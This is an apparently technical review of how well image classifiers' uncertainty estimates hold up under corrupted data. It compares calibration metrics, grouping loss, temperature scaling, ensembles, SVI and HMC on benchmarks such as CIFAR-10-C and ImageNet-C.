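| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

X and Y have the same Brier score for different reasons. Recalibration would lower Y's score to 0.622 but would not lower X's.

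For real networks, temperature scaling can measure part of the reliability term without grouping any images. It is a one-to-one recalibration, meaning that it never maps two different predictive distributions to the same one. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, use the fact that such a recalibration leaves the groups intact. Resolution therefore stays the same, and any fall in the score is a fall in the reliability term.

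For the plain softmax network that Ovadia and colleagues tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling lowers the Brier score by 0.077 and the NLL by 0.671 at the harsher quartile. These differences are rough, since the quartiles of the two methods may come from different test sets. They imply that miscalibration accounts for at least about 10% of the Brier score and 28% of the NLL. The true shares are probably larger, because a temperature chosen on clean images doesn't remove all the miscalibration on corrupted ones.

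Where the plain network's NLL is worse than that of a uniform guess, its reliability term is larger than its resolution.

Most of the rise in the Brier score on CIFAR-10 seems to come from lost resolution. The plain network's score rises by 0.504 between the milder and harsher quartiles. At the harsher quartile, its average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.288. If that gap were the same on every image, as in the simple network above, reliability would be about 0.09. This is only an estimate, but reliability would have to be several times larger to account for most of the rise.

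Miscalibration can also account for most of the rise in the Brier score, as Ovadia and colleagues found on advertising data when they randomly replaced some of the input features. The deep ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method in that test, but it stayed better calibrated than most of them over much of the range of corruption levels.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. With bins of confidence, often 15 of equal width, its formula is

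ECE = Σₛ (nₛ / N) |accₛ − confₛ|

Here nₛ is the number of images in bin s and N is the total. If the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 in the earlier example fall into different bins, the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15.

Calibration errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin holds two equal groups of images, one with a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.89, the other with a confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.81. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though the network is miscalibrated on both groups.

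Finer bins would fix this example, but they would not make the ECE the reliability term of a proper score. Ovadia and colleagues state that no proper score corresponds to it, and this can be shown for a yes-or-no event. Suppose some score had d(p, c) = |p − c|. For a fixed forecast p, the expected score S(p, c) is a weighted average of the penalties for "yes" and "no", so it is a straight line in c. The entropy e(c) would then have to equal S(p, c) − |p − c| for every p. But p = 0 makes e a straight line between 0 and 1, while p = 0.5 gives it a bend at 0.5, so no such score exists.

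The ECE therefore has no resolution term to measure the loss when a method no longer makes useful distinctions between images. The 2019 ImageNet results suggest how this can affect a ranking of methods. The table gives medians over the corrupted test sets, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 (1) | 0.667 (1) | 2.446 (1) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 (2) | 0.754 (5) | 3.046 (5) |
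| Last-layer dropout | 0.071 (3) | 0.723 (2) | 2.858 (3) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 (4) | 0.726 (3) | 2.837 (2) |
| Plain softmax | 0.102 (5) | 0.733 (4) | 2.912 (4) |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.106 (6) | 0.766 (6) | 3.504 (6) |

By median, dropout ranks second of six on ECE but fifth on both proper scores, the Brier score and NLL, behind the plain network it is supposed to improve. At all three published quartiles, dropout has a better ECE than the plain network and temperature scaling, but a worse Brier score and NLL than both.

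Dropout probably scored worse because it lost more in resolution than it gained in calibration. But the ECE covers only the top class, so poor calibration of dropout's smaller probabilities could also explain the result. In either case, someone who chose a method by ECE would run many passes through the network and get worse probabilities.

The 2019 paper states that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling and last layer methods". Its tables support the comparison with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet dropout does better than temperature scaling only in ECE. The tables are therefore a better guide than the quoted claim for choosing between these methods on a task like ImageNet.

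### Images with the same confidence but different chances

Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for individual images. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated for this group, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

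Let s be the stated probability of an event, c the observed frequency among cases with that stated probability, and q the true chance for the individual case given everything in the input. For a single event, the Brier score is also

E(s − c)² + E(c − q)² + E q(1 − q)

The first term is reliability. The second is the grouping loss, which measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases that get the same forecast. The third is irreducible, because it would remain even if the network forecast every true probability exactly.

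Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive this split for any proper score and work through a small case. Two kinds of input are equally common, with true chances of the event of 0.9 and 0.1, and the forecast is always 0.5. The reliability term is zero, so a calibration plot would look perfect, but the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible term is 0.09, for a total of 0.25.

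The grouping loss and the irreducible term sum to uncertainty minus resolution. If resolution falls under corruption, the images may have lost information about the class, which raises the irreducible term, or the network may fail to use information that remains, which raises the grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration reduces neither term, since it uses only the network's output. Reducing the grouping loss requires a network that keeps more of the information in the image.

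The true chances are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They consider only whether the top class is right, and divide the images into 15 bins by confidence. Within each bin, a decision tree splits the images into regions according to the network's internal features. The researchers then compare accuracy between the regions on images that weren't used to fit the tree. If predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.01. The method also corrects for differences between regions that arise by chance and for the variation that binning creates.

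They applied this to 27 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives results for four of them on clean images and on ImageNet-C's snow corruption at severity level 5. ConvNeXt Large is a modern convolutional network and ViT L-16 is a transformer.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, snow | Reliability, clean | Reliability, snow | Grouping loss, clean | Grouping loss, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
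| ConvNeXt Large | 84.1% | 43.8% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| ViT L-16 | 79.7% | 40.9% | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 20.9% | 0.004 | 0.070 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 4.9% | 0.001 | 0.051 | −0.001 | 0.002 |

ConvNeXt Large is better calibrated in heavy snow than on clean images, although its accuracy is almost halved. Its grouping loss in snow is at least 0.030, so the true chance of being right typically differs from the calibrated confidence by at least 17 percentage points (the square root of 0.030). Calibration does not measure this error, so someone who monitored only calibration would wrongly conclude that snow had improved the model's probabilities. Recalibrating the model with labelled snowy images reduced the reliability term to zero but left the estimated grouping loss at 0.031.

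When Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave each image one of 19 corruptions at random, the estimate for ConvNeXt Large fell to 0.016, and the estimates for most other networks fell too. They suggest that the differences created by one corruption may cancel those created by another.

Grouping loss can't be negative, so the slightly negative values show that the estimates contain errors of a few thousandths. The tree may also have missed relevant differences between images, so a value near zero on clean images doesn't rule out grouping loss. But grouping loss can't be as large on clean images, because if a network is right on 98% of the images in a bin, their true chances of being classified correctly can't vary much.

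### Choosing which images to leave unanswered

Grouping loss matters to anyone who wants a classifier to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. A threshold on confidence can't separate an easy image from a hard one if both have a confidence of 0.7, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an oracle that answers all the images it would get right before any of the others. Coverage is the share of images answered. An oracle with overall accuracy a gets every answer right up to a coverage of a, and a share a/coverage of its answers right beyond that. The gap between the oracle's accuracy and the classifier's at the same coverage measures how badly the classifier chooses when to abstain.

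On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, they tested four ways of producing confidences with three network designs. Temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging several networks changes the order of the images. (Averaging doesn't guarantee calibration, however. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that an average of calibrated classifiers is in general not calibrated itself.)

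Temperature scaling has little effect because it mostly keeps the images in the same order of confidence. The order can change only when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one image has logits −2, −3 and −3 and another has logits 0, −0.1 and −3. The first image has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but the lower confidence at a temperature of 3 (0.411 against 0.428).

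Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument seems too strong, because the order stays reversed over a range of temperatures past the crossing point, so a swap can occur even if the chosen temperature isn't exactly at that point. Rabanser and Papernot also cite earlier work in which temperature scaling did improve abstention. The measurements on CIFAR-100 are better evidence that the effect is usually small.

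On CIFAR-10-C, the gap widened as severity increased. Rabanser and Papernot take this to mean that abstention no longer isolates the easy images. That may be right, but part of the widening follows from lower accuracy alone. A classifier with accuracy a that abstains at random has an average gap of −a ln a over all levels of coverage. The average gap is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%, even though the classifier chooses images at random in both cases. A comparison across severity levels should therefore include the random baseline at each level.

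### Estimating reliability with many classes

The reliability term E d(p, c) of a proper score, which Gruber and Buettner call a proper calibration error, is a natural replacement for the ECE. For a strictly proper score, it is zero only if the whole predictive distribution is calibrated, so it includes calibration errors in classes other than the top one, which the ECE leaves out. Suppose a network gives a group of images 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and 60% of them are cats but the rest are trucks. The ECE for this group is zero, but the reliability term under the Brier score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

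Checking each class separately would catch this error, since none of the images given 0.4 for dog are dogs, but it can miss others. Gruber and Buettner prove that, with ten classes, a network can pass both the top-class and the class-by-class checks perfectly and still have a reliability term of at least 0.89. This is an extreme constructed case, and real networks are unlikely to get near that value.

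Checking full calibration requires comparing images with the same predictive distribution, but with many classes hardly any two images share one. Rounding probabilities to the nearest tenth doesn't solve this, because there are 92,378 ways to divide a total of one among ten classes in steps of 0.1, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. If every image ends up in its own group, the observed frequency is 1 for its true class and 0 for the others. The formula then gives a resolution of 0.9 and assigns the entire Brier score to reliability, as if perfect recalibration could reduce the score to zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes a milder form of this problem, in which a split computed from a finite sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

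The ECE needs fewer images, but chance inflates it too. In a perfectly calibrated bin with an accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and measured accuracy of about 0.012 with 667 images and 0.039 with 67. Gruber and Buettner found that this bias is most sensitive to the size of the test set when the network is well calibrated. A small test set can therefore make a well-calibrated network and a mediocre one look more alike than they are. For proper calibration errors, Gruber has since developed estimators whose bias vanishes as the test set grows.

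Researchers often reduce the problem to whether the top predicted class for each image is right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues did so because 50 images per class were too few to study each ImageNet class. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score exactly for such yes-or-no events, defining miscalibration as the difference in average score between the original and recalibrated forecasts.

With this reduction, the uncertainty term no longer stays constant under corruption. For the event "the top class is right", it equals a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy of 56.5% on clean images gives an uncertainty of 0.246, while its accuracy of 4.9% in heavy snow gives 0.047. A network that is almost always wrong in heavy snow, and gives its top class low confidence, can therefore get a better Brier score for this event there than on clean images. This score therefore shouldn't replace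 the full Brier score in a plot against severity.

The best way to compare methods is probably to use the full Brier score and NLL and measure how much each falls after a one-to-one recalibration. An experimenter can split the original photographs into two halves, fit a temperature to the corrupted copies of one half, and report the change in score on the corrupted copies of the other. This fall estimates a lower bound on the reliability term and requires no binning. A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, such as giving dogs probability that should go to trucks, and more flexible recalibration would need more images to fit.

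## How method rankings change from clean to heavily corrupted images

A method's negative log-likelihood (NLL) or Brier score usually rises when plotted against corruption severity. If two methods' curves cross, the method that is better on clean images is worse on heavily corrupted ones. For example, networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lead on clean images but lose that lead under corruption.

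Suppose method A has a Brier score of 0.10 on clean images, which rises by 0.12 with each severity level, while method B starts at 0.16 and rises by 0.10. Both score 0.46 at level 3, and at level 5 B is better, with 0.66 against A's 0.70. A ranking reversal along severity means that A scores lower than B at one severity level and higher at another, with the same trained networks at both levels.

Rankings can also reverse between datasets, but these reversals are weaker evidence about the effect of corruption severity. A new dataset requires new networks, often with a different design and a different version of each method, and any of these changes could cause the reversal.

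### The design of the 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues asked whether good calibration on clean data carries over to shifted data, and whether any method does well throughout. For images, they used a small convolutional network (LeNet) on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty? Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Under Dataset Shift" compares seven methods on CIFAR-10: the plain softmax network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, stochastic variational inference (SVI), and the last-layer versions of dropout and SVI. The ImageNet comparison omits full SVI, which, according to the paper, was difficult to get working on large datasets. The ensembles had ten members.

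All tuning used clean images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, an automatic search chose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate to maximize log-likelihood on 10,000 images held back from training. Ovadia and colleagues preferred log-likelihood to accuracy because it is a proper scoring rule. They did not run this search on ImageNet, which may have put methods with an extra setting, such as dropout, at a disadvantage there.

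They then tested every method on the clean test images and on 80 corrupted versions, made with 16 corruption types at five severity levels. Box plots show the results, with one box per method at each level. Each box spans the middle half of the 16 scores, and its whiskers extend to the best and worst scores. A tall box therefore means that the method performs much better on some corruption types than on others. The box's height doesn't show how much retraining the network would change the score.

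### Rotated and shifted digits

SVI has the lowest accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits but the best Brier score on strongly altered ones. Its Brier curve probably crosses at least one other method's, since the least accurate method on unaltered digits is unlikely to have the best Brier score on them. However, accuracy and Brier score are different measures, so these two results don't prove that the curves cross.

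SVI did well on the altered digits because it had the lowest confidence overall, and its confident predictions were right more often than those of any other method. Temperature scaling did badly, with a worse Brier score on these digits than nearly every method except the plain network.

SVI ranked first on MNIST, but the ensemble did best on the larger image datasets. The cause of this change is unclear. It could be the difference between digits and photographs, but it could also be the difference in how SVI was applied, since it covered every layer of the MNIST network but only some layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

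### Quartiles on CIFAR-10

The published CIFAR-10 tables give three quartiles of each method's score over the 80 corrupted test sets. These are the Brier scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Milder quartile | Median | Harsher quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.165 (1) | 0.299 (1) | 0.572 (1) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.215 (2) | 0.349 (2) | 0.633 (3) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.227 (3) | 0.392 (4) | 0.670 (4) |
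| Plain softmax | 0.243 (4) | 0.425 (6) | 0.747 (7) |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.246 (5) | 0.431 (7) | 0.732 (6) |
| SVI | 0.250 (6) | 0.363 (3) | 0.604 (2) |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.259 (7) | 0.416 (5) | 0.728 (5) |

The ensemble stays first throughout, while SVI moves from sixth to third to second. SVI starts less far behind than its rank suggests, because five methods lie within 0.032 of each other at the milder quartile. SVI trails the plain network by only 0.007 at that quartile and leads it by 0.143 at the harsher one.

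Each method's quartiles come from sorting all 80 of its scores, so the three columns do not correspond to mild, moderate and heavy corruption. The harsher quartile mixes difficult corruption types at moderate levels with easier ones at level 5. Because each method is sorted separately, the quartiles of two methods may also come from different test sets.

Quartiles of scores pooled across corruption types can suggest that the ranking changes with severity even when it doesn't. Suppose lower scores are better, and method A scores 0.1 and 0.2 under fog at two severity levels, and 0.8 and 0.9 under noise. Method B scores 0.3 and 0.4 under fog, and 0.5 and 0.6 under noise. A is better under fog and B is better under noise at both levels, so severity never changes the ranking. But A has the better lower quartile and B has the better upper quartile, so a table of quartiles would suggest that B overtakes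 A as the images get worse, although the ranking depends only on the type of corruption.

The labels of the NLL quartiles appear to be swapped, because the NLL falls from the "25th" to the "75th" percentile for every method while the Brier score rises. With the labels corrected, SVI climbs from fourth to third to second on the NLL as corruption increases, much as it does on the Brier score. With the printed labels, SVI would instead appear to drop from second to fourth.

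### CIFAR-10 at severity level 5

In *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) calculated separate scores for severity level 5, which avoids the problem of mixed levels. They used the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had released and added SVI networks they trained themselves. The table summarises the scores across the 16 corruption types on CIFAR-10, with the upper quartile describing the types on which each method does worst.

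| Method | Brier, mean | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | NLL, mean | NLL, median | NLL, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.844 | 1.779 | 1.753 | 2.587 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.697 | 0.765 | 0.876 | 1.846 | 1.957 | 2.467 |
| SVI | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.957 | 2.017 | 2.001 | 2.952 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.943 | 2.036 | 1.952 | 2.652 |
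| Plain softmax | 0.785 | 0.871 | 0.995 | 2.653 | 2.666 | 3.617 |

The ensemble ranks first in every column except the last, where temperature scaling beats it. Across corruption types, SVI has the second-best median Brier score, but temperature scaling has the second-best mean on both scores because it does less badly on the harshest types.

At level 5, the ensemble has a better mean score than temperature scaling, but dropout and SVI both have worse ones. This qualifies one of the main conclusions of the 2019 benchmark, in which Ovadia and colleagues write that, as shift increases, temperature scaling is "significantly outperformed by methods that take epistemic uncertainty into account". Dropout had a better Brier score than temperature scaling at all three quartiles over the 80 sets, so temperature scaling may well overtake it only at the highest levels.

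Krishnan and Tickoo also propose training SVI with an added penalty for predictions that are right but uncertain or wrong but certain. At level 5, SVI trained this way has a better mean NLL than the ensemble (1.633 against 1.779) but a slightly worse mean Brier score (0.646 against 0.639). Its NLL advantage again comes from the harshest corruption types. The upper quartile of its NLL is 2.158, against 2.587 for the ensemble, while the ensemble has the better lower quartile. So the best method can depend on the type of corruption, even at a single severity level.

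### ImageNet

The ensemble also leads at every quartile on ImageNet. It improves the plain network's median Brier score there by 0.066, while temperature scaling improves it by only 0.007, about a ninth as much. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling's improvement was about a quarter of the ensemble's.

Dropout has a worse Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) than the plain network at all three ImageNet quartiles, despite its better expected calibration error (ECE). At corruption level 5, however, its Brier score is slightly better on average (0.961 against 0.964) and clearly better at the median (0.967 against 0.987). This reversal doesn't show in the quartiles because they cover all 80 sets, only 16 of which are at level 5. The reversal has little practical value, since both networks' Brier scores are close to the 0.999 of a uniform guess and dropout's mean NLL at this level is worse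 than the plain network's (5.553 against 5.234).

Krishnan and Tickoo got SVI to work on ImageNet by using data to set the priors and the starting values of the weight distributions. At corruption level 5, its mean Brier score is 0.922, which is worse than the ensemble's 0.888 but better than the scores of the other five methods from the 2019 comparison. SVI was therefore missing from the original ImageNet ranking because it was hard to train rather than because it performed poorly under corruption.

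*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls the 2019 benchmark "the canonical demonstration that ensembles degrade most gracefully". This is right on ImageNet, where the ensemble has the best Brier score at every quartile and the smallest rise between the milder and harsher ones. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble also has the best score at every severity tested, but its lead over SVI shrinks because its score rises by 0.407, against 0.354 for SVI.

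### Why a single temperature fails

Temperature scaling fails under corruption because it corrects the amount of overconfidence that the network has on clean images, and corruption changes that amount. The mathematics shows what the fitted temperature does. Let β = 1/T, so that the logits z become βz. The NLL is the average over images of

ln Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βz(y)

where z(y) is the logit of the true class. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of

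Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z(y)

At the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the network's own probabilities.

Corruption upsets this balance. As the network makes more errors, the logit of the true class falls, but a wrong class often has a high logit instead, so the expected logit falls less. The derivative becomes positive, so a smaller β (a higher temperature) would lower the NLL. But the temperature is already fixed, so it does not adjust when the images change.

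Suppose a two-class network's top logit exceeds the other by the same gap on every image at a given corruption level. On clean images, the gap is 6 and the network is right 95% of the time. Without temperature scaling, its confidence is 0.998. A temperature of 2.04 lowers this to 0.95, which matches its accuracy and makes it perfectly calibrated. Now suppose corruption reduces both the gap and the accuracy.

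| | Clean | Moderate corruption | Heavy corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% | 55% |
| Confidence at T = 2.04 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Temperature needed for calibration | 2.04 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| NLL, unscaled | 0.302 | 1.507 | 1.818 |
| NLL at T = 2.04 | 0.199 | 0.819 | 1.015 |
| NLL at the temperature needed | 0.199 | 0.611 | 0.688 |

Confidence falls by 7 points while accuracy falls by 40. Temperature scaling still helps at every corruption level, but the remaining miscalibration grows as corruption increases. Choosing a temperature of 5.9 in advance would make the network miscalibrated on clean images instead, because its confidence on them would be 0.73.

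Real networks follow a similar pattern. Krishnan and Tickoo give the mean ECE on CIFAR-10 at each level for the plain network, with and without a temperature fitted to clean images. (They fitted this temperature with a version of their own penalty instead of the NLL.)

| Severity level | ECE, plain network | ECE with fixed temperature | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 2.1% | 54% |
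| 1 | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 7.3% | 47% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 11.8% | 36% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 36% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 27.7% | 12% |

Ordinary temperature scaling does better at level 5, with an ECE of 19.9%, but that is still far from calibrated.

A fixed temperature can also make predictions worse than no correction. If a network is underconfident on clean data, the fitted temperature is below 1 and sharpens its probabilities. If the same network is overconfident on shifted data, this sharpening raises the NLL, because the NLL is a convex function of the inverse temperature β and sharpening moves β further from its best value. This may explain the 2019 test on advertising data, where temperature scaling had a worse median Brier score than the plain network (0.391 against 0.385) and a worse median NLL (0.829 against 0.788).

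An ensemble can adjust its confidence on corrupted images without labels because averaging its members' predictions flattens the probabilities only for images on which the members disagree. This helps as long as they disagree more on the images they get wrong, but if they all make the same confident mistake, their average is just as confident.

### How many networks an ensemble needs

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on images with increasing Gaussian blur. Adding networks kept improving the results, but five were enough for most of the gain on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

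The formula for the Brier score explains why. For one image, let p be the predictive distribution of a randomly initialised and trained network, μ its average over all possible training runs, and δ the one-hot true label. Let V be the average squared distance between p and μ, which measures how much the networks disagree. The expected Brier score of an ensemble of M independently trained networks is then

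Σₖ (μₖ − δₖ)² + V/M

Only the second term depends on M, so an ensemble of M networks achieves a share 1 − 1/M of the improvement that an infinitely large ensemble would bring over a single network. This share is 50% for two networks, 80% for five, 90% for ten and 98% for 50. It is the same at every severity level, although the improvement itself is larger where the networks disagree more.

The formula also helps estimate whether the ensemble needed ten members to rank first. At level 5 on CIFAR-10, the plain network has a mean Brier score of 0.785 and the ten-member ensemble has 0.639. If the plain network is a typical member, five members would score about 0.655 and three about 0.677, both still better than temperature scaling at 0.697. Two members would score about 0.704, slightly worse than temperature scaling and SVI.

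Ten networks also have ten times as many weights as one, so the ensemble might have performed better simply because of its size. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters per layer. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Doubling the filters gives only roughly four times as many weights, not ten, but if size were the main reason for the ensemble's success, that increase should have brought at least some improvement.

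### Later comparisons

The 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues covers more methods, with 19 on CIFAR-10 and 18 of these on ImageNet. The remaining method had memory and stability problems on ImageNet. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 with each method and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The main test of robustness measures how well a method's uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. On ImageNet, the AUROC stayed almost constant from clean images to corruption level 5, while accuracy fell from around 78% to below 25%. This held for every method except the Mahalanobis detector, which separated right from wrong predictions poorly even on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the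 AUROC fell along with the accuracy.

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are robust on ImageNet, and suggest that its wide range of training images may be the reason. Their two experiments also differ in network design, pretraining and number of classes, so the size of the dataset is only one possible explanation. The AUROC also does not measure calibration. Calibration got worse for the plain ImageNet network in 2019, when its ECE rose from 0.057 at the milder quartile to 0.164 at the harsher one. The 2024 results that Mucsányi and colleagues cite for stable calibration on ImageNet come from level 1, the mildest corruption.

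They also report a logarithmic score by severity. On ImageNet, evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, came first at every level. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble came first in all but one setting. These results suggest that the top method rarely changes as corruption grows, but the score only measures how well each network predicts whether its own top class is right, so each network is scored on a different event. This task may be easier for a less accurate network if its errors are obvious, and evidential deep learning was less accurate on ImageNet. The full NLL avoids this problem because it scores every method on the same labels.

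Changing the dataset altered the rankings substantially. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods on 13 measures and calculated the correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.61 for the ECE, 0.36 for the logarithmic score and 0.16 for the corresponding Brier score. It was 0.5 or lower on nine of the 13 measures, and the best method also differed between the datasets on nine. Some of the reordering may be noise, since many methods scored nearly the same. Still, a ranking from CIFAR-10 is a poor basis for choosing a method for ImageNet, even when the images are uncorrupted.

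Many recent papers report too little to show whether method rankings under the proper scores reverse as corruption grows. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that networks are often best calibrated early in training, and developed a method that uses an early version of the network to limit its later confidence. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, their method has a lower ECE than most of its competitors at every corruption level. But they report only ECE for these images, so readers can't tell whether the method's probabilities are also better overall.

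Mahfoozi and colleagues report the NLL at all six corruption levels. Their best method, a transformer with Gaussian processes in its attention layers (the layers that combine information from different parts of the image), has the lowest NLL of the five methods at every level, but the ranking among the other four changes.

### Which reversals are larger than chance

Two methods convincingly swap ranks only if one scores better on clean images, the other scores better on heavily corrupted images, and both differences are too large to be explained by the random seeds used in training. A significant narrowing of the gap isn't enough, because the methods might end up level. Similar results at neighbouring severity levels aren't independent confirmations, because the same few networks produce all the scores, and a method with a lucky set of seeds may look good at every level.

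The clearest case in the results of Mahfoozi and colleagues is the comparison between the plain softmax network and RFF-CGP, another transformer with Gaussian processes in its attention layers. The table gives RFF-CGP's result minus the plain network's, so a positive NLL difference favours the plain network. The standard errors are calculated from the published intervals over five runs.

| Severity level | Accuracy difference | NLL difference | Standard error of NLL difference |
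|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.2 points | −0.035 | 0.012 |
| 1 | −1.7 points | +0.044 | 0.017 |
| 2 | −2.1 points | +0.053 | 0.018 |
| 3 | −1.7 points | +0.033 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −1.6 points | +0.024 | 0.019 |
| 5 | −1.3 points | −0.004 | 0.024 |

With five runs per method, a difference must be about 2.3 to 2.7 standard errors to pass the usual 95% test. RFF-CGP's lead on clean images and the plain network's lead at levels 1 and 2 both pass. The second apparent reversal, at level 5, is far too small to pass. However, five methods form ten pairs, and choosing the clearest reversal after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely.

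This reversal has more to do with accuracy than with calibration. The accuracies cross at the same point as the NLLs, and the two networks have almost the same ECE at levels 1 and 2. The reversal happens between clean images and the mildest corruption, so a test that compared only levels 0 and 5 would have missed it.

The crossing between the plain network and SNGP fails by the same standard.

The evidence that SVI does well under strong shift is firmer for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. Ovadia and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment ten times, and SVI led by a wide margin under strong shift, whereas the published CIFAR-10 quartiles have no error bars for training runs. The SVI networks that Krishnan and Tickoo trained are a partial replication, and they beat the plain network by 0.083 on the mean Brier score at level 5, which supports SVI's advantage under heavy corruption. But the reversal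 also requires SVI to start out behind the plain network, and the evidence for that is a difference of 0.007 between two quartiles, which retraining either network might remove.

Other methods can overtake the ensemble as corruption grows. In the 2019 test on advertising data, dropout overtook it on the Brier score once more than 60% of the values of the categorical features had been randomised, although the gap at the harsher quartile is just 0.002. In the Gaussian noise experiment with stochastic activation switching, the ensemble had the best NLL at level 1 and the worst at level 5, but the other methods had only one training run each. Both comparisons need repeated runs before they can justify choosing dropout or activation switching over an ensemble.

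## Why accurately sampled Bayesian networks lose their lead under corruption

One of the sharpest known reversals in ranking occurs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the method that comes closest to true Bayesian model averaging. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al.) compares a 20-layer ResNet averaged over HMC samples with a maximum a posteriori (MAP) network of the same design, which uses only the most probable weights. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network is over 5 percentage points more accurate. Under the strongest pixelation, which still leaves the objects recognisable to a person, the Bayesian network classifies 44% of the images correctly and the MAP network 69%.

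### How HMC samples the weights

HMC treats each setting of the weights as a position on a landscape whose height is −ln p(w|D), so probable settings lie in the valleys. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains this height as the potential energy of a moving particle, to which the algorithm adds kinetic energy. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for a fixed time and proposes its final position as the next sample. A computer can follow the path only in short steps, which introduces small errors, so the algorithm accepts or rejects each proposal with a probability that corrects for them.

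Every step needs a pass through the whole training set. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues took 5,000 steps per sample, drew 100 samples and discarded the first ten. That comes to 500,000 passes, against 300 for the MAP network. Wang and Aitchison (2022) report in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* that each sample for the ResNet took an hour on the 512 TPU chips.

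### Which corruptions do the damage

HMC takes so much computation that most of the experiments use small networks. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits and tested on corrupted ones. The last column is for stochastic variational inference (SVI) with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

| Test images | MAP | HMC | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
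| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

HMC does not outperform the MAP network on these clean digits, and its performance falls much further under noise and brightness changes. The gap is wider with a convolutional network. Under brightness and fog, a Bayesian network with a Laplace prior (one with heavier tails than a Gaussian) does no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stays above 90% accuracy. HMC is most competitive when the digits are sheared, scaled, rotated or moved.

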